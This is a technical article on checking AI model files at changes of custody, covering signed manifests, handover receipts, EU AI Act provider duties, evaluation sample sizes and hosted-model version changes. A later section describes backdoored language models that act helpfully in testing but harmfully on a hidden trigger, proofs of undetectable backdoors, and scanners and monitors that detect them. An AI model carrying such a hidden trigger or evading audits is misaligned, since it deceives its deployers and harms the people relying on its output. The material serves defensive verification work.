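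A buyer can prevent the problem by keeping the acquired company's account open, even if it is empty. According to a reply in *Claiming inactive username*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, the hub neither removes inactive accounts nor transfers their names. Under that policy, an unused name is safe until somebody deletes the account.

A deployer that verified the original developer's signature on each new download would also have rejected the stranger's model, because the stranger doesn't have the developer's key. But Sigstore ties signatures to a login identity, which may be an email address. If the buyer lets the old company's web domain expire, whoever registers it next might be able to recreate the address and sign as the old developer. So the buyer should keep the domain as well, and tell users which identity will sign from now on.

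### The argument for checking again

The case for a new check at a change of hands rests on four premises:

1. A past check shows the state of the files at one time, under one party's safeguards.
2. A transfer ends those safeguards or changes them.
3. The receiver usually cannot inspect the sender's safeguards.
4. A new check is cheap compared with the harm it could prevent.

If all four are true, the receiver should check the files before relying on the model.

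A comparison that passed at noon on Monday gives no information about Monday afternoon. People still trust the model on Tuesday because they have reason to believe nobody changed it in the meantime. Few accounts can write to the storage, a log records every write, and somebody reads the log. Without these safeguards, a check's result would be out of date almost immediately.

When a model's files are sent to someone else, the sender's safeguards no longer cover them. The sender's log doesn't record what happens on the receiver's disks or on any machine in between. In an acquisition, the files stay where they are, but different people decide who has access. Some transfers leave the safeguards intact, such as a copy between two regions that the same team runs, so this reason for a new check doesn't apply to them.

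A deployer can read a hub's description of its security, but it can't check the hub's access lists or find out whether a former employee's password still works. Large customers can negotiate a right to audit, which NCSC New Zealand suggests including in contracts. But even a good audit only describes how the supplier generally works, while a digest comparison tests the files that arrived.

In the invented production example from earlier, a check cost $2 and an altered model did $50,000 of harm a day. If an alteration lasted only one day, checking every transfer would be worthwhile as long as more than one transfer in 25,000 went wrong.

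An alteration missed at a handover is likely to last much longer than a day, because a receiver that skips the check will often take its reference digests from the altered files, and its scheduled checks will then pass. Suppose users notice a problem after 30 days. The harm is then $1.5 million, and the check pays for itself if files are altered in more than one transfer in 750,000.

The $2 doesn't cover finding out who should have signed the model and obtaining their public key by a trustworthy route. If this takes $400 of an engineer's time, the threshold for a 30-day alteration rises to about one transfer in 3,700. That is still low, and the engineer does this only once per supplier. Nobody has measured how often models arrive altered, so the argument depends on the possible harm being much larger than the cost. A student who downloads a small model for a weekend project has much less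 to lose and could reasonably skip the $400 of work.

### Objections

A model's signature travels with its files, but it protects nobody until the receiver verifies that it comes from the expected signer. The signature lets the receiver check the files without trusting the hub or anyone else who carried them, and this easier check is a reason to do it.

A download over an encrypted connection still calls for a new check, because encryption protects the files only in transit, not from changes made before the connection began. In Unit 42's demonstrations, the malicious model was already on the hub under the expected name, so an encrypted connection would have delivered it unchanged.

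A change of hands calls for a new check even if the sender has just done one. The sender's check is useful evidence that it sent the right files, but an intruder who controls the sender's machines may also control its checking program, and the sender could check one directory and then send another by mistake. The two parties may also have different versions in mind. If the deployer tested and approved version 2.0 and the developer sends version 2.1, the developer's check will pass, but the deployer will have received a model it never approved.

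Repeated checks add little delay. At the hashing speeds given earlier, checking the 140-gigabyte model takes three to seven minutes, so five handovers would add 15 to 35 minutes to a journey that probably takes days or weeks. The receiver's software can also compute the digests while the files are downloading, so much of the checking adds no extra time.

The objection about delay is right for copies within a single trust domain. Suppose traffic suddenly rises and a deployer copies its model to 200 new servers. The same safeguards have protected the files since the last check, and an administrator who could alter the copies could also alter the original. Each server should still check the files when it loads them, as OWASP's standard requires, but a separate handover check on each copy would only repeat that check.

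A company can easily stretch this exception too far by treating its whole network as one trust domain. The deployer should claim it only if the same people administer both ends of the copy and the same log covers both. A move from a widely shared test environment to production doesn't meet these conditions, so it needs a handover check.

### Tracing an alteration to one custodian

Checks at every handover also help show where an alteration happened. Suppose a developer signs a model in March and uploads it to a hub. An integrator, a company that builds applications from other firms' models, downloads it and later sends it to a cloud host, which runs it for a deployer. If nobody checks the files until the deployer does so in June, an alteration could have happened at any time since March, at the hub, the integrator or the cloud host, or in transit.

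Now suppose each party checks the files against the developer's signed manifest and keeps the result.

| Date | Who checks, and when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Hub, on receipt | Match |
| 9 March | Integrator, on receipt | Match |
| 30 March | Integrator, before sending | Match |
| 31 March | Cloud host, on receipt | Mismatch |

The host rejects the files on 31 March, so the altered model never reaches the deployer's users. If the records are accurate, the alteration happened between the integrator's check on 30 March and the host's check the next day. Investigators have one day of logs to read instead of three months.

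Without the check on 30 March, the last known match would be on 9 March, and the alteration could have happened in the integrator's storage during the following three weeks or during the transfer. Checks on receipt narrow an alteration to the period between one receipt and the next, which includes the sender's storage as well as the transfer. The sender also has to check immediately before sending to show whether the alteration happened in storage or during the transfer.

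The integrator might still dispute the result and blame the host. The two companies can avoid this by agreeing that a transfer is complete only when both have signed the same list of digests. The integrator would then remain responsible for the files until the host had confirmed them. This also protects honest custodians, because a host with signed records of a match on receipt and another on return can show that it passed on the same files it received.

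Such records show whose systems to search first and whose other customers may need a warning. They can't identify the person who made the change, because an outside intruder may have used the integrator's systems without its knowledge. Google expects that tamper-proof records built on top of signatures could automate a significant part of the response to such incidents. NCSC New Zealand says that a record of a dataset's custody and changes can help people identify malicious modifications early.

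Legitimate changes make tracing harder. After a contractor fine-tunes the model, its digests are expected to differ from those in the developer's manifest, so somebody has to record that new digests replaced the old ones and why. In *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, Sharif (2026) proposes a chain of signed records, each containing the digest of the one before it. The chain runs from the training data through the weights, any quantised copy and the deployment to individual answers. A verifier can follow it backwards and will notice any altered link.

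Sharif's draft expired in October 2026 and was never adopted as a standard. Its links correspond to stages of production, so a hub that only stored the model would add no record. A company that wants to trace custody would have to add its own handover records.

### What Google and ETSI recommend

Google wants users to verify a model's signature when someone uploads the model to a hub, when someone selects it for deployment in an application, and when a developer uses it in another training run. The model usually passes from one team or company to another at these points. Google says this advice assumes that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

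Google's list covers most of the seven cases. A deployer that verified the expected signer when selecting a model would catch the re-registered account name. The list doesn't cover an acquisition, because nobody uploads, selects or trains anything when the owner changes. A company that follows Google's advice should therefore add changes of owner and administrator to the list.

ETSI's standard addresses changes of ownership directly, but it puts the duty on the sender. Under provision 5.5.1-1, a developer or system operator that decides to transfer or share ownership of a model or its training data "shall involve Data Custodians and securely dispose of these assets". The provision is meant to prevent security problems from passing from one AI system to another, but it doesn't require the new owner to check anything.

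In the ETSI standard, a Data Custodian is whoever controls the permissions for, and the integrity of, the data a model uses. A cloud host that only stores the weights has custody in the sense used here, but wouldn't necessarily be a Data Custodian. Because the provision applies to transfers of ownership, uploading a model to a rented server doesn't trigger it.

A sender that follows the provision too quickly could destroy useful evidence. If it deletes its copy on Monday and the receiver finds a mismatch on Wednesday, there may be no clean copy left to compare with or to send again. The two parties should finish the handover check before the sender disposes of anything.

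Other provisions partly fill the gap. ETSI requires developers and system operators to have processes and tools to track and authenticate their assets, and to assess any external provider they work with. It also requires them to re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use. A receiver that conforms to the standard therefore has to test how a model behaves, but has no explicit duty to compare the model's files with the hashes the developer must publish. Comparing them before testing would make sense, since test results are of little use if they come from the wrong files.

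### When a provider's legal duties move

The European Union's AI Act places most duties for a high-risk AI system on its provider, broadly the company that develops the system or has it developed and markets it under its own name. Another company can take over these duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, which reproduces the law as of 27 July 2026, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider if it does any of the following:

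- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

A separate rule makes a product manufacturer the provider of certain safety components that are sold or put into service under the manufacturer's name.

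Moving files is not on the list. A recruitment firm that sells another company's screening system under its own brand can become the provider without handling any files, although the two companies may allocate the duties differently by contract. A cloud host does not become the provider by storing the same system, even if it could change every weight.

Digests also don't establish the legal position. Correcting a spelling mistake in the chat template changes a digest but is unlikely to be a substantial modification, and a company could change a system's intended purpose without changing any files.

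The EU amended Article 25 in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The text from the Council of the EU (2026) keeps the three conditions but specifies what the original provider must give the new one. This includes technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for purposes such as testing. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

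The amendment also adds suppliers of AI models to the third parties that must have a written agreement with the provider of a high-risk system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools and components are exempt, unless they are supplying a general-purpose AI model.

Article 25 doesn't mention digests or signatures, so a new provider should ask for the signed manifest along with the technical documentation. A company that builds on someone else's model should include the manifest in the written agreement. Otherwise, either one may have to answer for a system without being able to show that its files are the ones the original provider tested and documented.

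Article 24(3) of the AI Act comes closer to the idea of custody. It requires distributors to ensure that storage and transport conditions don't jeopardise a high-risk system's compliance while they are responsible for it, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). For an AI model, this could plausibly include protecting the files from alteration, though the rule doesn't explicitly require this.

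The trade federation Leaseurope reports that the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products, instead of from August 2026. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) noted in June that the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the value chain. A company that fine-tunes a high-risk system may therefore not yet know whether it will become the provider. In the meantime, it can keep the signed manifests from before and after the fine-tuning, which would show exactly which files it changed.

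## What the receiving party should check

In a handover check, the sender supplies a reference and the receiver compares the files with it. Suppose a hospital licenses a language model that drafts discharge summaries from doctors' notes. The developer sends the files to a cloud host, which runs the model for the hospital. The host takes custody of the files, but the hospital is responsible to its patients for the summaries, so the developer, host and hospital all have a part in the check.

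### The handover in order

1. The developer signs a manifest for version 3.2, the release the hospital ordered. It lists 38 files, 30 of which hold weights. The developer tells the hospital separately which manifest digest belongs to version 3.2, and checks the files once more immediately before sending them.
2. The host and the hospital obtain the developer's public key by a different route from the files. The hospital received it with the contract in January and confirmed it by phoning a number it already had. The host gets the key from the hospital.
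3. The host puts the files in quarantine, which is storage that no production server can read and where nobody can edit a file after it arrives.
4. The host verifies the signature on the manifest. It doesn't open any model files yet, because some formats can run code when a program opens them.
5. The host recomputes the 38 digests and compares them with the manifest.
6. The host confirms the version and completeness. The manifest's digest should be the one the developer gave for version 3.2, or an attacker could supply an older release with a genuine signature. All 38 files should be present, with no others beside them.
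7. The host signs a receipt that gives the manifest's digest, the time, the result and the name of whoever ran the check.
8. All three organisations keep the manifest and the receipt. The host moves the files to read-only production storage, where its servers will check them again on loading.

The receipt can be short because the manifest's digest identifies all 38 files. The hospital never handles the files, but it can compare the digest in the receipt with the one it got from the developer. It still relies on the host's word that the check took place, unless it asks for remote attestation.

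### A file that fails twice

On the first attempt, 37 files match. Weight file 22 has the right size but the wrong digest. The host leaves everything in quarantine, and the hospital keeps using version 3.1.

The host keeps the failed copy, notes its digest and downloads file 22 again. If the second copy had the expected digest, that would suggest the first was damaged in transit. If it failed with a different digest, that would suggest a faulty connection or disk. But the second copy has the same wrong digest as the first. Random damage would almost never produce the same bytes twice, so the host is probably receiving the same altered file each time. The file could come from a cache along the route, so the host downloads a third copy directly from the developer's server, and it has the same wrong digest.

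The developer now compares the file on its download server with the original in its archive. The archived file matches the manifest and the server's file doesn't, so the alteration happened on the server. The comparison also shows what changed, which a digest can't show. If one block of 4,096 bytes has turned to zeros, a failing disk is the likely cause. Small changes to selected weights would look much more like an attack.

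The developer sends the archived file, and the host repeats the whole check. The host then signs a receipt that records the failures and the eventual match. The developer also has to warn other customers who downloaded file 22 from that server.

If the developer responds to the first failed check by sending a new manifest that fits the altered file, the host should refuse it. The digests would match, but nobody would have explained the change. A legitimate correction should have a new version number and a stated reason, and the hospital should approve it before the host accepts it.

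### When the old digests should fail

If the files should be identical, comparing their digests shows whether they changed. If somebody was supposed to change them, the digests should differ from the old ones, and a match means the change wasn't made. For example, if the hospital pays a contractor to fine-tune the model and the weights come back with their old digests, the contractor has returned the original weights.

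A mismatch doesn't show that the contractor made the right change, or that it made no others. So the receiver needs a signed record of what the contractor did, new reference digests and usually a re-evaluation.

| What happened to the model | Old digests of the weights | Can the receiver repeat the step exactly? | What the receiver needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, moving or restoring a backup | Should match | No need | The old manifest |
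| Conversion to another file format | Should fail | Usually | A signed record, new digests and a short test |
| Compression to fewer bits | Should fail | Sometimes | A signed record, new digests and the full safety tests |
| Fine-tuning of the weights | Should fail | No | A signed record, new digests and a full evaluation |
| Fine-tuning with a separate adapter | Should match for the original model | No | The old manifest, a signed record and digests for the adapter, and a full evaluation of the two together |

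The record should list the digests of every input and output of the step, along with the software, the settings, the date and the person responsible. After verifying the signature, the receiver takes its new reference digests from this record. If it computed them from the delivered files instead, it would approve whatever had arrived.

C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* shows one way to write such a record. C2PA develops a format for signed statements about the origin of images and video, and the guidance extends it to models. A fine-tuned model's record names two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. An adapter's record names the same two, because the adapter can't work without its base model. One sample in the guidance uses SHA-1, a hash function for which researchers have constructed collisions, so anyone who copies the sample should use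 SHA-256 instead.

A model's name is a poor substitute for a record because, as Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, a compressed model often keeps the original's name even though it calculates differently. They also note that an adapter loaded onto the wrong version of its base model has undefined behaviour, and that no standard tool enforces the correct pairing. The hospital can enforce it by having the loader compare the base model's digests with those in the adapter's record.

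Format conversion is the easiest of these changes to check. If the converter only repackages the weights, the receiver can load both versions in an isolated environment and compare the weights one by one. The weights should be equal even though the files differ.

### Compressed models and intermediate stages

Compression changes a model's weights, so the original's test results may no longer apply. Requirement 3.2.7 in *C3 Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control* covers quantisation, pruning (which removes weights) and distillation (which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one). Before deployment, the deployer must run the same safety and alignment tests on the compressed model as on the original. The deployer must also keep the results as a separate record tied to the compressed model's version or digest.

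The requirement is at Level 2, which OWASP recommends as a minimum for most production systems. It would stop the host from quantising the hospital's model to save memory and then presenting the developer's original test report.

Using the same safety tests matters because a compressed model can keep its general knowledge and still get worse in other ways. Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) observe in *UNICOMP* that studies comparing compression methods have mostly tested knowledge, so their own framework also measures reliability. The hospital would be worse off with a quantised model that still passes a medical exam but omits a drug allergy more often.

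Under requirement 3.6.4, which applies at Level 3, developers must verify each stage of fine-tuning before the next begins. They must also register each intermediate checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) as a separate artefact. If stage two turns out to be faulty, the developer can return to the output of stage one instead of starting again.

These checks can catch tampering that a check of the finished model would miss. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) describes an insider who alters a recently saved checkpoint and then forces the training run to restart from it. Training continues from the altered weights and the developer signs the result, so every later comparison with that signature will pass. A training program that verified a signature on the checkpoint before restarting would have rejected the altered copy.

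### Why nobody can check a model by retraining it

With ordinary software, a customer can sometimes rebuild a program from its source code and compare the result's digest with that of the supplier's file. If the build is reproducible, a different digest is evidence of tampering. Cesarano and Monperrus explain why this check fails for trained models.

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can change a total. In common 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format can't represent 100,000,001 and rounds it to 100,000,000. Reordering the sum as (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. During training, thousands of processors on a GPU add numbers in an order that depends partly on which finishes first. The software may also choose different methods for the same operation. Most of the resulting differences are tiny, but they compound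 over millions of training steps because each step starts from the result of the previous one.

Two training runs with the same data on the same machines therefore produce different weights, even when nobody tampers with either run. If the hospital could afford to repeat the developer's training, it would get a different digest whether or not somebody had tampered with the original run.

Other steps are easier to reproduce. Cesarano and Monperrus propose using ordinary digest comparisons for the predictable steps, such as preparing the data, saving the model in a file format and quantising it, and relying on a signed account of the process only for training. Suppose a contractor cleans 50,000 of the hospital's old notes, fine-tunes the model on them and quantises the result. The hospital can repeat the cleaning and the quantisation and compare its output with the contractor's, but it has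 to trust the signed record of the fine-tuning.

Quantisation gives the same bytes only with the same setup. If the hospital reproduces the contractor's file exactly, that is strong evidence that the contractor quantised the model as stated. If it gets a different file, it should first check whether its setup differed from the contractor's.

Cesarano and Monperrus also discuss two ways to check training itself. One would test whether a repeated run falls within the normal range of variation, and the other would use secure hardware to certify the process. Neither yet works at the scale of the largest training runs.

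### A bill of materials for training

Nobody can reconstruct a training run afterwards, so somebody has to record it while it happens. The record is usually a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what went into a model. OWASP requires one for every deployed model at Level 1. If the developer writes it by hand, the receiver can only trust the developer that its contents are accurate.

Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, built a training platform that writes the list itself. An engineer submits a dataset, a model and the training settings, but can't run any other code. The platform trains the model in an isolated container and records:

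- the input files, including the dataset and the base model;
- the settings, such as the batch size and the number of passes through the data;
- the software environment and the computing resources used;
- the outputs, including the trained model, its test measurements and the logs.

The platform computes a SHA-256 digest for each file and signs the whole record. A receiver can ask the platform to verify the record, or upload a model to see whether its digest matches the one in the record. The platform can also fetch all the files from its storage and check them together.

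This check took about 0.4 seconds per job, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. The time needed is therefore unlikely to be an obstacle, although the researchers tested only small jobs on one laptop-class machine.

A bigger obstacle is that the platform, a proof of concept, supports only classification and regression on images and tables, using the TensorFlow software. It could document a model that sorts X-rays, but not the hospital's language model. Vandendriessche and colleagues chose these limits because an engineer who could run arbitrary code might falsify the record.

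An accurate bill of materials can describe a harmful model. The platform checks that a dataset has the right structure, but a poisoned dataset with valid structure will pass, and the record will contain its correct digest. If somebody later discovers the poisoning, they can use the digest to look for every model trained on the data.

### How many prompts a test needs

Re-evaluation can find faults that are missing from the records, but only if they appear during the test. Suppose the model invents a medication in one summary out of 1,000. The probability that n summaries are all clean is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about n = 3,000. The hospital therefore needs about 3,000 test prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

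In general, the number is about three divided by the rate. The last column assumes that the hospital produces 2,000 summaries a day.

| How often the fault occurs | Prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it | Frequency in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 20 a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2 a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | Once every 5 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | Once every 500 days |

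A hospital that sees no invented medications in 3,000 tests still can't rule out that the model will invent two a day. Whether the hospital can accept that rate depends on how reliably doctors catch mistakes before they sign the summaries.

The calculation assumes that the test prompts resemble real notes and that the reviewers recognise the fault. If the reviewers miss half the invented medications, the hospital needs 6,000 prompts. If every test note comes from the cardiology ward and the fault affects only children's doses, no number of these prompts will reveal it.

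Comparing two versions can take even more work. Suppose the original model omits an allergy in 2% of summaries and the quantised copy does so in 3%. The hospital would need about 3,800 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It can reduce the number of prompts by giving both versions the same notes and studying the cases where they disagree.

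The hospital should also set its pass mark before testing, as OWASP requires for safety evaluations at Level 1. Otherwise, a team with a launch date may find reasons to accept whatever result it gets.

### Backdoors from before the signature

Random sampling works for faults that occur at random, but it may miss a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If somebody planted a backdoor before the developer signed the model, every digest will match and the receiving party will still get a model that contains it.

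If a backdoor's trigger is a string of eight random letters and digits, there are about 218 trillion possibilities, and trying them all at 1,000 prompts a second would take almost 7,000 years. A trigger can also be something ordinary. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes earlier research in which models behaved helpfully during evaluation but harmfully when the operator's instructions contained a certain year. A tester could easily try later dates, but would first have to think of testing dates at all.

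Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a model can contain a backdoor that no practical test can detect. They imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm plants a backdoor and secretly sells advice to applicants, who change a few digits of the requested amount and always get approval.

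Their first proof concerns testers who can query the model but can't see inside it. It applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. Roughly, the attacker adds a hidden component that changes the answer when the small details of the input contain a valid digital signature. A tester without the attacker's key would have to forge a signature to find even one input where the backdoored model and the original differ. This assumes that forging signatures is infeasible, and signed manifests rely on the same assumption. The proof leaves open whether someone with the weights could find the hidden component.

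The second proof covers testers who have the weights and the training data, but it applies to a much narrower range of models. One construction uses a method called random Fourier features and assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Another uses a simple network with one hidden layer and assumes that certain faint patterns in random data are hard to find. In each case, the attacker follows the prescribed training method on the real data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. No efficient test can then distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one.

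This second proof shows that access to the weights doesn't guarantee finding a backdoor in general, but it doesn't cover large language models, so backdoors in those may still be detectable. Goldwasser and colleagues also found that their signature-based backdoors can survive further training. If the customer specifies the training method, it could supply the random numbers itself and demand proof that the firm used them correctly. But this would help little when the customer is paying for the firm's expertise in choosing a method.

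### Searching for a backdoor without its trigger

Recent experiments are more encouraging, because real attackers may not use the best possible backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) announced research towards a practical scanner for models with downloadable weights. Models often memorise the poisoned examples that taught them a backdoor, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then looks for fragments that cause unusual outputs and internal patterns.

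According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed working triggers for most of six models with a more variable backdoor, which made them write insecure code. If the hospital had put the chance of a fixed-output backdoor at 1%, a clean scan would lower it to about 0.12%. This assumes the scanner works as well on the hospital's model as it did in the tests, where the largest model had 14 billion parameters. Because only 13 clean models were tested, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as one in five.

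In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried Microsoft's method on a backdoor they had trained and found only weak signs of memorisation. Their own method doesn't depend on memorisation. They train a trusted second model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the second model learns the normal behaviour but not the hidden one. They then give both models a wide range of new prompts and look for those where the internal activity differs most.

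One test model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. The prompts that triggered this stood out by a wide margin, and related prompts stood out a little, which could lead an investigator to the trigger. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of the relevant prompts, the method scored 0.78, against 0.18 for a random order. For a backdoor triggered by a fixed code word, it scored only 0.40, against 0.17, because few natural prompts are related to a code word. The researchers also included some topics close to the triggers in their test prompts, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. An investigator with a narrower collection might see nothing unusual.

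Other results depend heavily on the test case. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5% accuracy with no false positives, but only for a single backdoored model. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models with various implanted behaviours and an automated investigator to look for them. Models were easier to audit when they had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents rather than demonstrations, and harder to audit when they had also been trained to resist questioning. The investigator did best with tools that used other models to generate diverse prompts.

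A deployer can also watch for the moment when a backdoor activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which simple classifiers used a model's internal activity to separate imminent misbehaviour from normal operation almost perfectly, without information about the trigger. The models came from controlled experiments, so a hospital shouldn't expect the same accuracy, but such a monitor could keep working long after the handover.

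### When to repeat the whole evaluation

Under ETSI's provision 5.2.3-3, a developer or system operator that plans to use a released model has to evaluate it again. A separate provision requires system operators to test before deployment, with the developer's support. The hospital and the cloud host could both count as system operators, so they should agree on who will do the testing. ETSI doesn't say how extensive the testing must be, or whether it must be repeated if the same model is transferred again.

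Several arguments favor a full evaluation at every transfer. The sender may have chosen tests that make the model look good, and the Coalition for Secure AI lists fraudulent evaluation results among the threats to models. The receiver may use the model for something the sender never tested. Testing methods also improve, so testers may now be able to find a fault that last year's evaluation missed.

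These are good reasons for the hospital to run its own evaluation before it first uses the model, but weaker reasons to repeat it each time the same files move. If a doctor needs two minutes to review a summary, a test with 3,000 prompts takes 100 hours. If the host moves the model six times a year, full testing at every move would take 600 hours. With the same prompts and identical files, most of that time would go to confirming known results. The hospital would learn more from 18,000 different prompts, which it could run without waiting for a transfer. They would give it a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 6,000 summaries.

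A model whose files match can still behave differently on a new host. Cesarano and Monperrus note that the software that runs a model translates its operations for particular hardware, which can alter the numerical results. The host may also use different settings. The hospital can test for this by running 200 fixed prompts and comparing the answers with saved ones. It should turn off the random choice of words and ignore harmless differences in phrasing. This test has a 95% chance of revealing a problem that affects 1.5% of prompts, which is enough to catch a badly configured server but not a rare fault.

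A sensible rule is to compare digests at every transfer, run the short test when the software or hardware changes, and repeat the full evaluation when the weights or the intended use change. A new chat template or adapter also calls for a full evaluation, because either can affect every answer.

Loss of trust is harder to deal with. Suppose the developer discovers in September that an intruder had access to its training machines from March to May, and it finished training version 3.2 in April. The hospital's files match the manifest, but this only confirms that the hospital has the suspect model. Testing it on another 3,000 ordinary prompts could reveal clumsy tampering but would be unlikely to reveal a secret trigger. If the developer finished version 3.1 before March, the hospital should return to that version after checking the files against digests from before March. Otherwise, the hospital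 should stop using the model until the developer can supply one trained on clean machines. If the hospital can't manage without the model in the meantime, it can scan for backdoors and require a doctor to compare every summary with the original notes.

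## Models used through a provider's service

The hospital in the earlier example never handled its model's files, but it could compare the host's signed receipt with the developer's digest. Most companies that use a model through a provider's service get neither a receipt nor a digest. They send text over the internet and receive text back. The provider or its cloud host holds every file, so they can't compute digests themselves. Unless the provider offers remote attestation, they can rely only on what the provider tells them and on the model's answers.

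### What can change behind the same name

Suppose an insurer uses a hosted model to mark incoming letters as urgent or routine. It tested the model in March and has used the same model name in every request since. By June, the provider could have made any of these changes without the insurer noticing:

- It trained the model further or replaced it with a newer version, so the weights are different.
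- It stored the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory.
- It rewrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each letter, or adjusted a filter that blocks certain answers.
- It began routing some requests to a smaller, cheaper model at busy times.
- It moved the model to another cloud company's machines.

The insurer sees only the answers. Letters about burst pipes that came back as urgent in March might now come back as routine.

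Many model names are aliases, which point to whichever version the provider currently recommends. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) traces the DeepSeek alias deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months. A customer can avoid these changes by requesting a dated version where the provider offers one, but the provider could still change the system prompt, filters or numerical precision under the same dated name.

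### Moving from the developer to a cloud host

Developers often sell a model both through their own service and through cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Suppose the insurer switches from the developer's service to a cloud host in June and keeps the same model. It should treat the switch as a change of hands, because it now relies on a copy that different people can alter, under different safeguards. This applies even if the host has held its copy for a year and nobody gains control of the files on the day of the switch.

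Services that offer the same model can also differ without any tampering. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure applies default content filters that OpenAI's own service does not, which changes the model's answers. Together AI discloses that it serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a four-bit format, while Groq serves the same weights without disclosing the precision. Hosts also retire models on different dates. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon listed it until 10 September, 143 days later.

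Before switching, the insurer should send the same test letters to both services and compare the answers. It should also ask the host which model version, precision and filters it uses.

A developer can also move its service to a new cloud company. That company's administrators then gain custody of the model, but the insurer's code and invoices may stay the same. The insurer can count on hearing about the move only if its contract requires the developer to announce it.

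### Nine providers and no complete link

Customers rely on providers' published safety evaluations when they choose a model. Abraham and Bucknall examined whether an outsider can confirm that the model in service is the one the provider evaluated. They scored nine companies that offer their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) on 29 questions, and also looked at seven hosts. The average score was 16.4 out of 37, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8.

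| What the provider offers | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Dated or otherwise versioned model names | 9 |
| Numerical results from safety tests | 7 |
| A documented way to request a fixed version | 5 |
| A published list of the version behind each alias | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact version tested | 1 |
| A way to trace an answer to the evaluation of the version that produced it | 0 |

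OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 calls the tested models gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but doesn't state which dated versions they were. Customers can request a dated version, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. They can't tell from the report whether that version was the one tested.

Anthropic is the one partial exception. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released version, although some figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions. A customer still can't confirm that this version produced a given answer, because the model name in the response is only what the provider reports.

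The host Replicate comes closest to a solution, because it identifies each version by a digest of its contents and keeps old versions available. The digest protects against honest mistakes, such as an alias that moves to a new version. Abraham and Bucknall argue that an evaluator who records the digest can later verify that the host is serving an identical copy. That seems too strong, because a customer without the files can't recompute the digest, and a dishonest host could report the old digest for a new model.

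One researcher scored the providers, and a co-author audited the evidence without rescoring them. The scores cover only what providers make public, and a large customer may be able to negotiate more in its contract.

The contract can also limit testing. Six of the nine providers have terms that restrict benchmarking or that they could interpret as restricting it. Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit benchmarking, while the other five prohibit certain competing uses. An insurer that tests its own letter sorter hardly competes with the provider, but it should get the provider's written agreement before automating the tests.

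### What the standards require

OWASP's standard has a separate group of requirements for hosted models in *C3 Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control*. Under Level 1 requirement 3.5.1, the customer must keep an inventory of the hosted models it depends on, including the provider, the endpoint, the model's name and version where available, and any fallback or routing arrangements.

Two requirements apply at Level 2. Under 3.5.2, a change in the provider's model, version or routing must trigger a new security evaluation before the customer continues using the model in high-risk work. The requirement doesn't mention switching providers, but the insurer's move to a cloud host could bring a different version or routing, so a new evaluation makes sense there too. Under 3.5.3, the customer must log the exact model name that the provider returns, or record that it returned none.

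These rules work well for changes the provider announces. But if the provider changes the weights and keeps the name, the log looks the same and nobody knows a new evaluation is due.

Under Requirement 3.5.4, at Level 3, a high-assurance system must stop using a model or get explicit approval to continue if the provider doesn't disclose enough about the model's identity or its changes. OWASP doesn't define "sufficient" information, so a strict assessor could conclude from the scorecard that none of the nine providers publishes enough. Every high-assurance customer would then need approval to continue.

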